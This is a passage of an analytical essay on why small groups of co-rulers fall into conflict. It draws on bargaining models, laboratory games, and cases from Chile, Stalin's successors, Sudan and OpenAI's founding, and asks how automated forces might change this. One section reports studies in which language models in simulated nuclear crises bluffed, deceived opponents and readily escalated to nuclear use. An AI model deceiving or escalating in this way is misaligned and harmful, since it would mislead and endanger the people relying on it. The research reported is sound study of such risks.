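For three or four co-rulers, distrust seems a more serious problem than free riding. A group this small has little room for free riding, and each member can see that his own resistance may be decisive. The studies also assume that resistance requires many people, whose leaders must mobilise them at some risk. But a co-ruler with an obedient force could resist by himself within minutes. He would still have to guess what the remaining ruler would do, since that ruler might gain by joining either side, as the case of A, B and C shows.

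### Sharing power arms the other side

In the models above, allies want to keep the power they have. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, asks when a ruler will agree to give them more. He builds on *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023), which defines power sharing by two elements: an institution that divides the spoils, and a shift of coercive power from the ruler to the other side. Earlier models mostly left out the shift of coercive power. It matters because a defence minister with troops can use them against the government that appointed him, as happened in Chad three years after a 1979 power-sharing agreement.

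In Paine's model, an opposition can threaten revolt only occasionally. When it does, the ruler would like to placate it with temporary benefits, but the opposition knows these may stop once the threat has passed. A lasting share of power solves this problem but also makes the opposition stronger.

A one-step simplification shows why the ruler may refuse to share power. Suppose the prize is worth 1, an ally has a 30 per cent chance of winning a revolt, and a fight destroys a share *d* of the prize, here a tenth. The ruler expects 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 from fighting now. To satisfy the ally for good, he would have to give him a command that raises the ally's chance to 60 per cent. The ally could then demand 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, leaving the ruler 0.46, so the ruler would rather face the revolt. Both would do better if the ally took the command and asked for no more than, say, 0.32, but the ally cannot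 make a binding promise to do so. In this simplification, the ruler shares power only if doing so raises the ally's chance of winning by no more than *d*/(1 − *d*), or 11 percentage points in this example. This is the same as Powell's limit for patient rulers.

The prospect of a better deal can also cause conflict before the ruler has shared any power. An ally who expects to be much stronger after a future deal may accept temporary benefits today and wait for it. This tempts the ruler to delay the deal, but the ally would revolt if it were never offered. For some values in Paine's model, the only equilibrium has both acting unpredictably. The ruler sometimes shares power and sometimes stalls, and the ally sometimes accepts the delay and sometimes revolts.

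A dictator can also keep the peace by arming an ally. Dictators can go back on a deal by reshuffling ministers, closing parliament or ignoring the courts, and they have fewer opportunities to do so when their ally is better armed. Paine finds that, under some conditions, an ally will accept a deal only if it gives him more force. But the deal must not strengthen the ally so much that he prefers to attack, or that the ruler prefers to fight at once.

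Some evidence shows that the danger is real. Paine cites research on Africa in which members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government launched coups more often than members of excluded groups, and succeeded more often. Leaders there often keep the defence ministry for themselves or for members of their own party. Rulers presumably choose which groups to include partly by how dangerous they would be if excluded, so these comparisons do not show exactly how much a post adds to the likelihood or success of a coup.

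The hidden assumption is that an office brings followers with it. A minister of defence is dangerous because officers obey him. If the army is automated and he lacks the credentials to control it, he commands nobody, so a ruler can give him the ministry without fear, but the office also gives him little protection. Access to the systems themselves is what matters among co-rulers, and there AI might ease Paine's trade-off. Soldiers who can guard a palace can generally also storm one, so with a human army it is hard to give someone the means to defend himself but not to attack. This may be easier with machines, for instance if each ruler could block changes to his own systems but could not enter his partner's. It is unknown whether defence and attack can be separated in this way, and a partner who could only defend himself could not help a third ruler under attack.

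AI may also weaken the reason for sharing power. *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* (2020) starts from the standard idea that strong outside threats push a ruler to share power at the centre, even though this puts insiders in a position to overthrow him quickly. A ruler who controls officers' promotions can better tolerate this risk. If AI ends domestic threats from outside the ruling group, a partner is still dangerous but no longer useful, unless the rulers have a foreign enemy that neither could face alone.

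## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

Researchers can rarely separate one cause of conflict from another using records of real dictatorships, and they can't rerun a purge to see whether it would still have happened if the victim's promises had been binding. In a laboratory game, they can make similar comparisons by controlling which player grows stronger, what each player knows, and whether promises are binding. The drawback is that students playing for a few dollars stand in for the rulers.

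### Switching enforcement on and off

In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015), each participant played a national leader bargaining with another over 10 points, worth 50 cents each. The two countries start out equally strong, and a war at that stage would leave each with 5 points minus a cost of 2, or 3 points. Country A then grows stronger, and a war after that would leave A with 7 − 2 = 5 points and Country B with 3 − 2 = 1. A names the share it wants before the shift and confirms it afterwards, and B can accept or fight at either stage.

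In one version, the computer enforces A's first demand. A can ask for 7 points, because the remaining 3 are as much as B would get by fighting. In the other version, A can change its demand after the shift. A would raise it to 9, leaving B with 1, so B should fight at once, whatever A has proposed. The same people played both versions, with a new opponent in every round, and conflict was much more common when the computer did not enforce the first demand.

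This is good evidence that a commitment problem can make people fight when nothing else about their situation has changed. It does not show how large a power shift co-rulers could go through without fighting, because A makes the last offer in Quek's game. A therefore keeps everything saved by avoiding war, and even a small shift should lead to war. If B could name the final division instead, he would give A 5 points and keep 5, which is better than the 3 he gets by fighting early. A war in this game destroys 40 per cent of the prize, and at that level of destruction Powell's patient rulers would stay at peace through a far larger shift than one from 50 to 70 per cent.

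Quek also compared people who knew each other's cost of war with people who did not, and found no significant difference in how often they fought. This is weak evidence that secrets are harmless. Without enforcement, theory predicts war whether or not there are secrets. With enforcement, the secret gave players little reason to fight. The instructions in the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* show that players in the secret condition had a cost of 2 and knew only that the opponent's cost lay between 0 and 4. A's best demand is then 6 or 7 points, and an opponent whose true cost is 2 has no reason to refuse either. The secret also concerned the cost of fighting, which Fey and Ramsay found much less dangerous than uncertainty about who would win.

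### A longer future

In Powell's theory, patience makes a power shift more dangerous, even though people often cooperate better when they expect to meet again. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this prediction on 72 students. In every period, player A offers player B a share of a prize of 1. If B refuses, both pay 0.2 and a lottery gives one of them the whole prize from then on. B's chance of winning is 70 per cent in the first period and 30 per cent afterwards. Half the students played a short version, with a 30 per cent chance of continuing after each period, and half played a long version, with a 70 per cent chance.

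In the short version, fighting in the first period is worth 0.80 to B, and A can credibly offer him as much as 1.07. In the long version, fighting is worth 2.13, but A can credibly offer at most 1.56. Theory therefore predicts peace in the short version and certain conflict in the long one.

The students moved only partly in that direction. In the second half of the experiment, when they knew the game better, they refused 63 per cent of first offers in the long version and 51 per cent in the short one, a gap that chance might explain (p = 0.08). The gap was much clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, of which they refused 61 per cent in the long version and 35 per cent in the short one. Many refusals in the short version were sensible, because B needed about 0.73 to do as well as by fighting and the average offer was only 0.63. The acceptances in the long version are harder to explain, because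 no offer there was good enough.

Overall refusal rates were almost identical in the first half of the experiment, so the difference appeared as the students gained experience. Tingley also ran the long version with students on a game theory course. Those who had already heard the lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse, though the margin of error ran from −5 to 25 percentage points. If understanding the situation better does make people fight more, excellent strategic advice, from an AI or anyone else, would not necessarily make co-rulers safer.

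Tingley notes that McBride and Skaperdas independently reached a similar result with a different game, in which no outside power shift occurs. Two equal players share 100 points in each round, and each must spend 30 on arms. A fight destroys 30 points, but the winner takes all the points in later rounds and no longer needs arms, much like Powell's rulers who tire of standing guard. Fighting is the better choice once the chance of another round is greater than 30/(30 + 60), or one in three.

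The 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles chose to fight 27 per cent of the time when there was no later round, 63 per cent when the chance of another round was 50 per cent, and 66 per cent when it was 75 per cent. Both players had to choose peace to avoid a fight, so the share of pairs that stayed at peace fell from 51 per cent to 13 per cent and then to 8 per cent.

These students clearly saw the value of getting rid of a rival for good. But they had no way to agree to spend less on arms, and they made a single choice that governed every later round, so the game could not show whether they would have negotiated a way to avoid fighting. Fights also destroyed the same amount however heavily the players were armed. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on this game, argues that cooperation becomes more likely if fights between better-armed players destroy more. That seems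 right for most armies, but it may be less true of automated forces that an attacker hopes to capture intact.

### Coin tosses and payments that nobody has to honour

Powell objected to settling disputes by lottery because the loser can ignore the result. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) gave losers that option. Two students compete for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar. They may toss a coin for it, but if either rejects the result, they enter a contest where each player's chance of winning equals his share of their total spending. Self-interested players would each spend 25 francs and expect a net gain of 25, so the loser of the toss should always reject the result.

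In the first version, everyone saw a toss. In the second, a toss took place only if both players asked for one. In the third, each player also had to pay 5 francs. The 198 participants kept the same partner for 30 periods.

| Version | Both players saw the toss | Losers who accepted the result | Conflict avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss imposed | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Toss optional and free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
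| Toss optional, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Most losers kept the bargain, though in theory they should have broken it. Kimbrough and colleagues think the fee made losers more reliable because it served as a signal, since someone who pays for a toss probably means to accept the result. The fee also put so many people off that this version had the most conflict. Five pairs that never used the paid toss cooperated in another way, by spending so little in the contest that they averaged more than 90 francs a period. Ninety francs was the most they could have earned by paying for a toss and honouring it every time.

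Much of this honesty may have been self-interested. A loser who rejects the result of the toss gains about 25 francs now, but if his partner never cooperates again, he loses about 25 in every later period. Cheating is clearly profitable only near the end. Kimbrough and colleagues left the last period out of their main analysis because the approaching end affected behaviour, though they report that other cut-offs did not change their conclusions. A toss for supreme power would resemble that last period more than the earlier ones, because the winner could prevent any further tosses.

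Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, gave each of 104 students a new, anonymous partner in every period, which largely removed any reason to build a reputation. The prize was 60 points, worth two dollars, and the contest worked in the same way. In two of the three versions, one player could first offer the other a payment to stay out. Sixty-eight per cent of pairs avoided a fight when accepting the payment ruled one out, but only 14 per cent did when the recipient could take the payment and fight anyway.

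In that second version, recipients accepted 327 of the 370 payments offered, yet only about 75 of 540 encounters ended without a fight. At least three-quarters of the people who took the money must therefore still have fought. The contrast with the coin toss fits the idea that people had kept their word largely because they would meet again, but the comparison is imperfect because the bargains differed as well as the partners.

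Non-binding payments still helped, and 61 per cent of what they saved came from players who fought but spent less on it than when payments were impossible. Binding payments did not always prevent fights. Recipients refused about a third of them, even though the refused offers averaged 23 points and a fight in that version was worth less than 4 on average. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning or resent an unequal split. Co-rulers might still fight for either reason, even if they could make perfectly binding promises.

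The fights were also far more wasteful than theory predicts. With no payments allowed, self-interested players should have spent half the prize on fighting each other, but the students spent nearly all of it, leaving 1.4 points out of 60. A review that Kimbrough and colleagues cite found overspending in 28 of 30 such experiments. Co-rulers who expect a fight to destroy little of the prize may therefore be wrong about how much each will spend on it once it starts.

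Another coin-toss experiment, *Resolving Conflict by a Random Device*, found that a toss agreed in advance prevented some fights between players of similar strength. The underlying model predicts that a much stronger player will prefer to fight, because a fair coin gives him worse odds than a contest would. A coin weighted to match the players' strengths, as in Powell's lottery, should remove that reason to fight.

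### Whether honesty would survive larger stakes

These experiments are weak evidence of what someone would do to rule a country, because little money was at stake. The loser of the coin toss in Kimbrough and colleagues' experiment gave up about 25 cents by keeping his word. Participants in the side-payment experiment earned $22 on average, including $20 for taking part.

Quek partly defends the use of small stakes. The theory depends on the relative sizes of the payoffs, which an experiment can reproduce, not on their absolute size. People may also trust each other less when a broken promise could cost them their lives, in which case the experiments understate the commitment problem. This is a fair defence of the experiments as tests of the theory. It gives much less support to the hope that people will behave better than the theory predicts, because a person's dislike of cheating does not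 grow in proportion to the payoffs.

*Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) models people who are honest but find it hard to overcome temptation. If this gets harder as the temptation grows, which seems likely, many people who would honour an agreement over a dollar would break one over an army. Large stakes should also weaken some of the harmful departures from theory. Someone who turns down a dollar out of resentment might not turn down a province. Larger stakes would therefore probably bring behaviour closer to what the theory predicts, which is encouraging where promises are binding but discouraging where they aren't.

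Rulers who have spent years removing rivals may also keep fewer promises than student volunteers, or enjoy winning more. But co-rulers would know each other far better than two strangers at computer terminals, which might help them sustain small recurring bargains, such as yearly divisions of revenue. That familiarity would do less to protect a ruler whose partner had one chance to remove him for good.

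Experiments that pay volunteers small sums cannot show how people act when the loser may be killed, and their percentages cannot be used to estimate how often co-rulers would fight. More than a quarter of McBride and Skaperdas's students chose to fight when it could only reduce their expected earnings, so some of the conflict in any such experiment comes from confusion or mischief. The differences between versions of an experiment are more reliable than the percentages themselves. All five main experiments also involved pairs, which leaves out the alliances that form among three or more rulers. And wherever a promise was binding, the experimenter's software enforced it without fail, while co-rulers would lack such enforcement.

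### Language models in a crisis

Co-rulers might leave some of their bargaining to AI systems, in which case the systems' own behaviour would matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, through simulated nuclear crises spanning more than 300 turns. Without being told to, the models predicted their opponents' moves, expressed concern about credibility and closing windows of opportunity, and sometimes signalled intentions they did not plan to carry out. All three readily crossed the nuclear threshold.

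The three models escalated in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient when a scenario had no fixed end, but took nuclear gambles when it faced a deadline. Gemini 3 Flash was aggressive and willing to deceive throughout. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its targets even as it escalated to strategic nuclear war. Payne concludes that training on human feedback set thresholds for escalation without ruling it out. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these profiles are out of date. The effect of the deadline is still worth testing on their successors, because rulers face much the same kind of deadline when they expect a partner's AI systems to overtake their own by a certain date.

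The models' behaviour is poor evidence about human rulers. Payne thinks they probably learned their strategic reasoning from human writing, including the literature on strategy. A model that talks about striking before an opportunity passes may be repeating the theory, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. Models also have no life or fortune to lose. A nuclear crisis also involves both hidden intentions and fear of future weakness, so escalation cannot be traced to a single cause the way it can in Quek's game.

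In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) recounts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior changed considerably with the scenario. Other researchers have found that several models escalate, and that models play differently from one repeated game to another. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues built a system that reached a human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances that no rule obliges them to keep.

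The language of the instructions might also matter. Payne ran every simulation in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asks whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make a model more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, which are closer to what co-rulers would have to negotiate.

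These experiments don't show what a ruler would do with such a system. He could overrule its advice, instruct it to be cautious, or pick the most aggressive model available to make his threats believable. But if he let it act alone, his own intentions would protect his partner less. He might sincerely promise not to attack, and his system might still bluff or gamble as a deadline approached, without being told to. His partner would then have to judge the system as well as the ruler, and if the system's behavior changed with small details of the situation, even its owner might not be able to predict what it would do.

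## Case histories of small groups that shared control

Real co-rulers have risked their careers and often their lives, which no experiment can ask of its participants, but nobody can rerun their disputes with one condition changed to test what caused the outcome. This section follows four groups: the four commanders who took power in Chile in 1973, the colleagues of Stalin who divided his powers in 1953, the two generals who ruled Sudan together until 2023, and the founders of OpenAI, who argued in 2017 about who would control a powerful AI they hoped to build. The founders commanded no armed force, so their case is evidence only about bargaining over control.

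These four cases can show what the rulers were bargaining over and what kept a bargain from lasting. They are too few to show how often shared rule breaks down, and they are well known partly because something went wrong. Much of the testimony comes from winners or litigants, who had reasons to slant their accounts.

### Chile: a veto for each commander

Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile*, the junta that took supreme command consisted of General Augusto Pinochet of the army, Admiral José Toribio Merino of the navy, General Gustavo Leigh of the air force, and the director of the Carabineros, the uniformed police. Each kept command of his own service, and the army was by far the largest.

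The four commanders of Chile's junta at first planned to take turns as president, with Pinochet going first. Robert Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* uses the junta's records to reconstruct what replaced that plan. During 1974 Pinochet took over executive power for good, which ended the rotation, and by the end of the year he had the title of president. The junta as a whole kept the power to make laws and change the constitution, but it had to act unanimously, so each of the other three commanders could block any law.

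Barros argues that Pinochet never gained the supremacy usually credited to him, because the other commanders kept significant powers. Most accounts instead describe his government as one-man rule, on the assumption that an autocrat can always free himself from rules that get in his way. A veto on paper is worth little in a dictatorship, but each of these commanders could back his veto with a separate service that had its own officers and weapons.

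Leigh was the junta's most troublesome member. He disliked the free-market economic programme and wanted the military to say when it would leave power. *Constitutionalization without Transition* (Barros 2009) explains that the junta had issued constitutional acts in 1976 to hold off foreign critics without giving up power, which started a sharp argument among its members about whether military rule should continue. In July 1978 Leigh told an Italian newspaper that Chile needed a timetable for returning to civilian government. Within days the other three members signed a decree declaring him unable to continue in office. Army troops reportedly took up positions around air force installations, but nobody fired a shot. Most of the air force's generals left the service with Leigh.

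This only just counts as open conflict. It qualifies because Leigh lost his place to people he could not have beaten in a fight. It happened because a promise failed. The unanimity rule gave Leigh a veto, but the others got round it by removing him. This was easier in 1978 than in 1973 because Pinochet had spent five years gathering strength through the presidency, army promotions and a secret police that reported to him. Svolik's model of power taken in small steps fits this rather well. Secrecy had little to do with the conflict, since Leigh had put his views in a newspaper and his colleagues could count his aircraft. The stake was not obviously indivisible either, since rulers can move the date of an election forward or back.

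It is harder to explain why Merino and the police chief went along with Leigh's removal. In the earlier example of rulers A, B and C, a weaker ruler refuses to help expel a partner because he would be next. Merino helped, and kept his own seat until 1990. The most likely reason is that Leigh's seat and its veto went to another air force general, Fernando Matthei. If, using invented numbers, the army has a strength of 5, the navy 3, and the air force and police 2 each, the three smaller services together outweigh the army by 7 to 5. They still do after Leigh's removal if Matthei acts independently. If Pinochet had taken over the air force, he would have outweighed the navy and police by 7 to 5, and Merino would have had good reason to side with Leigh.

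Matthei did prove independent of Pinochet. Under the constitution of 1980, the commanders continued to act as the legislature, and in 1988 Pinochet lost a national vote on whether he should have another eight years in power. Matthei acknowledged the result to reporters that night before the government had done so, and the other commanders would not help Pinochet overturn it. Barros set out to explain why the regime left office under rules it had set itself.

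Co-rulers with automated forces might lack this protection, because captured machines would obey whoever had captured them. An air force, by contrast, has officers who can supply a successor who starts with some standing of his own.

### Moscow, 1953: an arrest in a meeting

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and his colleagues began dividing up his powers the same day. Georgy Malenkov became head of the government, Nikolai Bulganin took the defence ministry, and Nikita Khrushchev soon ran the party's central office. According to Marxistarkiv's *Om fallet Berija*, the leadership merged the ministry of state security with the interior ministry, put Lavrentiy Beria in charge, and made him a deputy premier. McColgan, in *Stalin is Dead! Examining the Post-Stalin Succession Crisis*, thinks Beria looked like the most likely successor in those first months. He controlled the whole security apparatus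 and, unexpectedly, also led the new government's reforms.

Stalin's successors agreed to lead collectively, so that each would keep his post and none would become another Stalin. Nobody could enforce the agreement, and one of the leaders controlled the guards who protected the group.

In Khrushchev's later account, reported in Time's *Khrushchev*, he took Malenkov aside and warned him that Beria was "sharpening his knives". Holding Beria would be harder than arresting him, because his men would be in the next room and could arrest everyone else on his order. The plotters therefore turned to the army. General Moskalenko, the air-defence commander, agreed to help, and ten more generals and marshals joined him, including Georgy Zhukov. According to Babel's *71 years ago the bloody Soviet KGB leader Lavrentiy Beria*, generals arrested Beria on 26 June at a meeting of the Presidium, the party's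 ruling committee.

The two sides in Moscow were in much the same position as Fearon's two gunslingers. Suppose they were otherwise evenly matched, and that surprise raised the attacker's chance of winning to 90 per cent. Under the condition for first strikes given earlier, no division of power could have satisfied both sides unless a fight destroyed at least 44 per cent of what they shared, and an arrest in a meeting room destroys almost nothing. The 90 per cent is a guess, but a much smaller advantage would lead to the same result.

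Beria could in principle have bought peace by giving up the guards, or the police altogether. He had good reason not to, because Stalin had executed both of his immediate predecessors as head of the secret police, and a Beria without policemen would have depended entirely on his colleagues' goodwill. They in turn could not feel safe while he kept the guards. That is a commitment problem on both sides, and it does not require that Beria was really planning a coup. His colleagues only had to fear that he might be. (Khrushchev had every reason to exaggerate that fear afterwards, because it turned a plot into self-defence.)

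The plotters won because they kept their plan secret from Beria. According to Babel, Beria was so confident that he did not take his main rivals seriously. In a letter from prison, which the Wilson Center has published, he reminded Khrushchev that they had always been good friends and assured Bulganin that he had never harmed him. Beria controlled the largest surveillance system in the country, but he evidently missed a plot involving more than a dozen people. Better information would hardly have produced a settlement, since Beria would presumably have arrested the plotters if he had found out in time.

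Beria's colleagues had him shot in December 1953. They also executed or imprisoned many of his officials, including the interior minister of Soviet Ukraine, on charges that Marxistarkiv calls hastily invented and contradictory. After that, the party leadership took care to keep the secret police under its own supervision.

Power did not stay evenly shared, and Khrushchev became the dominant leader. He pushed Malenkov out of the premiership in 1955 and defeated him again in 1957, along with several other senior leaders. This time the losers lived, and Malenkov ended up running a power station in Kazakhstan. A ruler who expects to survive defeat has less reason to strike on suspicion alone, so sparing the losers may have made later struggles less dangerous.

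### Sudan: two armies and two timetables

Sudan's two rulers each had an army. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan commanded the regular army, including its aircraft and tanks. General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force with up to 100,000 fighters, according to some estimates reported by Dawn. Both men helped remove the dictator Omar al-Bashir in 2019. They then shared power with civilians until October 2021, when the two generals forced the civilians out in a coup. Burhan headed the ruling council, and Hemedti was his deputy.

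The coup led to mass protests and the loss of much of Sudan's foreign financial support. In December 2022 both generals signed a framework agreement with civilian groups. Under it, the military would leave politics and the RSF would join the regular army, but the signatories put off deciding how.

The army wanted to complete the merger in two years, and the RSF wanted ten, according to media reports cited in The National's *Delayed political deal in Sudan to be signed on April 6* (2023). A military source told the Sudan Tribune that the army's delegation had withdrawn from the talks because it rejected the ten-year plan. The two forces also disagreed about who would command and control the committee overseeing the merger, as Africanews' *Sudan fails to meet deadline to form civilian govt* (2023) reported. The parties postponed the signing of the political deal from 1 April to 6 April, missed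 that date too, and then missed the 11 April deadline for forming a civilian government. On 15 April the two forces began fighting in Khartoum.

The eight-year difference mattered so much because the merger itself would have shifted power from Hemedti to Burhan. Hemedti could no longer have used the units that moved into the army to protect himself or his income, and once all of them had moved, Burhan could easily have dismissed him. For Burhan, ten years was long enough for Hemedti's force, which had its own revenue, to outgrow his.

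Suppose the two were evenly matched, and that a quick merger would raise Burhan's chance of winning a later fight from 50 to 90 per cent, while a slow one would first raise Hemedti's from 50 to 70. By Powell's condition for patient rulers, Hemedti would rather fight than accept the quick merger unless war would destroy at least 29 per cent of the prize, and Burhan would rather fight than accept the slow one unless war would destroy at least 17 per cent. So if both men expected a short war that would destroy little, either timetable would have given one of them a reason to start it. Nobody knows the real figures, but the timetable each man proposed shows which shift in power he feared.

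The dispute over the committee looks like a quarrel about an indivisible stake, because a committee can have members from both sides but somebody has to have the final say. The final say was valuable because whoever held it could speed up the merger, slow it down or stop it, so the dispute was also about who would be stronger later.

Fear of a surprise attack probably contributed to the war. In the days before it began, RSF units moved close to an air base at Merowe, in the north, and the army publicly protested. The RSF had no aircraft, so it had an interest in attacking the army's planes before they could take off. Each side blames the other for firing first.

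Observers misread the last weeks before the war. In early 2023, XCEPT's *A critical juncture for Sudan's democratic transition* noted the heavy military presence in Khartoum and the generals' contradictory public statements, but said that foreign pressure and preliminary agreements had apparently eased the danger of a confrontation. Such progress can be misleading when there is a commitment problem, because both sides can sign general principles without giving up any strength. The danger is greatest when one side is about to hand over troops.

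Neither general seems to have expected the war he got. By the end of 2025 it had driven more than ten million people from their homes. The army had retaken Khartoum that spring, and in October the RSF had captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. Each side then had its own government and controlled a large part of the country, and no settlement was in force. Misjudged strength could help explain why the war started, since the two forces had never fought each other and each may have hoped for a quick win. It is a poor explanation for the later years because each side had by then seen what the other could do, a point Powell made about civil wars in general. The original problem remained, because whoever disarmed first would still be at the other's mercy.

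Chile's commanders avoided this particular difficulty, since nobody tried to merge the navy into the army.

### OpenAI: control of something not yet built

In June 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk a plan for a new AI laboratory. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that meant, a committee of five would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* record Musk's reply that he agreed with all of it. OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit, without the proposed committee.

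Each member of this group could damage the project by leaving, though none had soldiers. Musk brought money and a famous name. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever led the technical work. By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever told Musk there was reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence. The founders all agreed to set up a for-profit company, and then had to decide who would control it.

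OpenAI (2024) later published the main emails and messages. Musk's go-between, Shivon Zilis, wrote that Musk was fairly firm about owning 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. According to DW, Altman testified in 2026 that an early figure had been 90 per cent. Musk proposed four board seats for himself and three for the other founders. This would give him control at first, but the board would grow to twelve or perhaps sixteen members as investors came in. With sixteen members, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum.

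This plan's rule for adding directors made the promised dilution hard to rely on. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have held the board at seven members and kept a four-to-three majority for as long as he liked. Musk wrote that his control would "change quickly", and he may well have meant it, but the rules would have let him change his mind.

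In an email titled "Honest Thoughts" on 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over the AI. They feared he would keep that control as the company made progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had evidently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build such an AI.

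That is a clear statement of a commitment problem caused by a power shift. Suppose the researchers could have destroyed half of the project's value by leaving in 2017, but only a twentieth by leaving when the AI was nearly finished. They would have lost most of their bargaining power by then, so whether Musk kept his promises about that stage would have depended on his goodwill.

Musk feared a broken promise too. He answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool giving them "free funding" to create a start-up. They could leave with knowledge he had paid for. Each side therefore wanted the other to commit first.

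Unlike rulers, these people had courts that could hold them to a contract. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk said that his stake would have shrunk quickly and that the others went back on what they had agreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). These accounts may both be true. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid a dictatorship based on AI. A contract may have done little to reassure them, because a court could not enforce it against someone who no longer had to obey courts.

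Hidden intentions mattered as well. Brockman and Sutskever told Altman in the same email that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, or how the project connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about their own concerns for fear of losing both men as partners. Nine minutes after they finally spoke openly, Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and that discussions were over. Their openness exposed a disagreement that a side payment would not fix. Brockman and Sutskever had offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, and refused only a structure that could leave one person in sole command.

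OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was defending itself against Musk in court, and calls and meetings left fewer records. Each side has accused the other of quoting selectively. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had taken snippets of Brockman's private journal out of context. But OpenAI printed the emails of 20 September at length, and they were written during the dispute, so the reasoning in them is better evidence than anything a witness said nine years later.

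The founders did not reach an agreement, and OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being. Musk proposed merging it into his car company, Tesla, but the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported, so the court never decided whether anyone had broken a promise. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

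### Personality, ideology and foreign backing

Someone who knew these people might find power shifts a far-fetched explanation and blame personality instead. Musk may have been unable to share control, and Beria may have frightened everyone who met him.

Altman said in court that Musk was generally unwilling to trust others with important decisions and had made it a rule to join only ventures where he was in charge, Quartz (2026) reported. Brockman testified that when the others refused Musk absolute control at a meeting in 2017, he thought Musk was going to hit him, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Both men were defendants, but their descriptions are consistent with the terms Musk asked for in writing.

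Personality explains part of the OpenAI case. A different investor might have accepted a quarter of the votes from the start. But Brockman and Sutskever objected to the structure as well as to Musk, and wrote that it was a bad idea to create one that would let him become a dictator if he chose. A person's character matters most when nothing else limits what he can do later, so it probably matters more among three or four co-rulers than in a large government, where one difficult person is easier to work around.

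Ideology explains some of the cases much better than others. In Chile, Leigh wanted a different economic policy and an earlier return to civilian rule, and he might have kept his seat if he had agreed with Pinochet. Ideology explains Beria's fall less well. Three weeks after his arrest, a telegram from the British Commonwealth Relations Office (1953) set out two theories about policy: that Beria had resisted the new leadership's concessions at home and abroad, or that he had wanted to take them too far and too fast. Policy is a weak explanation if it can account for his fall whichever side he took. Malenkov and Khrushchev also continued many of the reforms after his death, which suggests that they had objected to his power more than to his programme.

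Foreign governments played a part in two cases. In Chile, outside criticism prompted the constitutional acts that set the junta arguing. In Sudan, Egypt supported the army, and United Nations experts and others have reported that the United Arab Emirates armed the RSF, which the UAE denies. XCEPT observed that Burhan and Hemedti were already making separate foreign visits before the war. A foreign patron can make a ruler more confident of winning and less worried about the cost of fighting, both of which narrow the range of deals that would keep the peace. Patrons can also keep a war going when the fighters would otherwise run out of money. Foreign support probably explains more about why Sudan's war lasted than about why it began in the month when the merger was due to be settled.

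Supporters of the old Bashir regime also had an interest in wrecking Sudan's transition, and XCEPT named them as potential spoilers. If they helped provoke the fighting, the war was only partly a failure of bargaining between two men. Even then, a provocation is much more dangerous when rulers already have reason to strike first.

### How much each group needed followers

The cases differ widely in how closely they resemble rulers who need nobody. Chile's commanders needed their officers. Leigh's generals were willing to leave with him but not to fight for him, and Pinochet could replace him only because another air force general agreed to take the job. By 1988 the junta also needed the voters, at least in that its members were unwilling to ignore them. Followers restrained the rulers throughout, so Chile's relatively peaceful record is weak evidence that rulers with obedient machines would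 be as peaceful.

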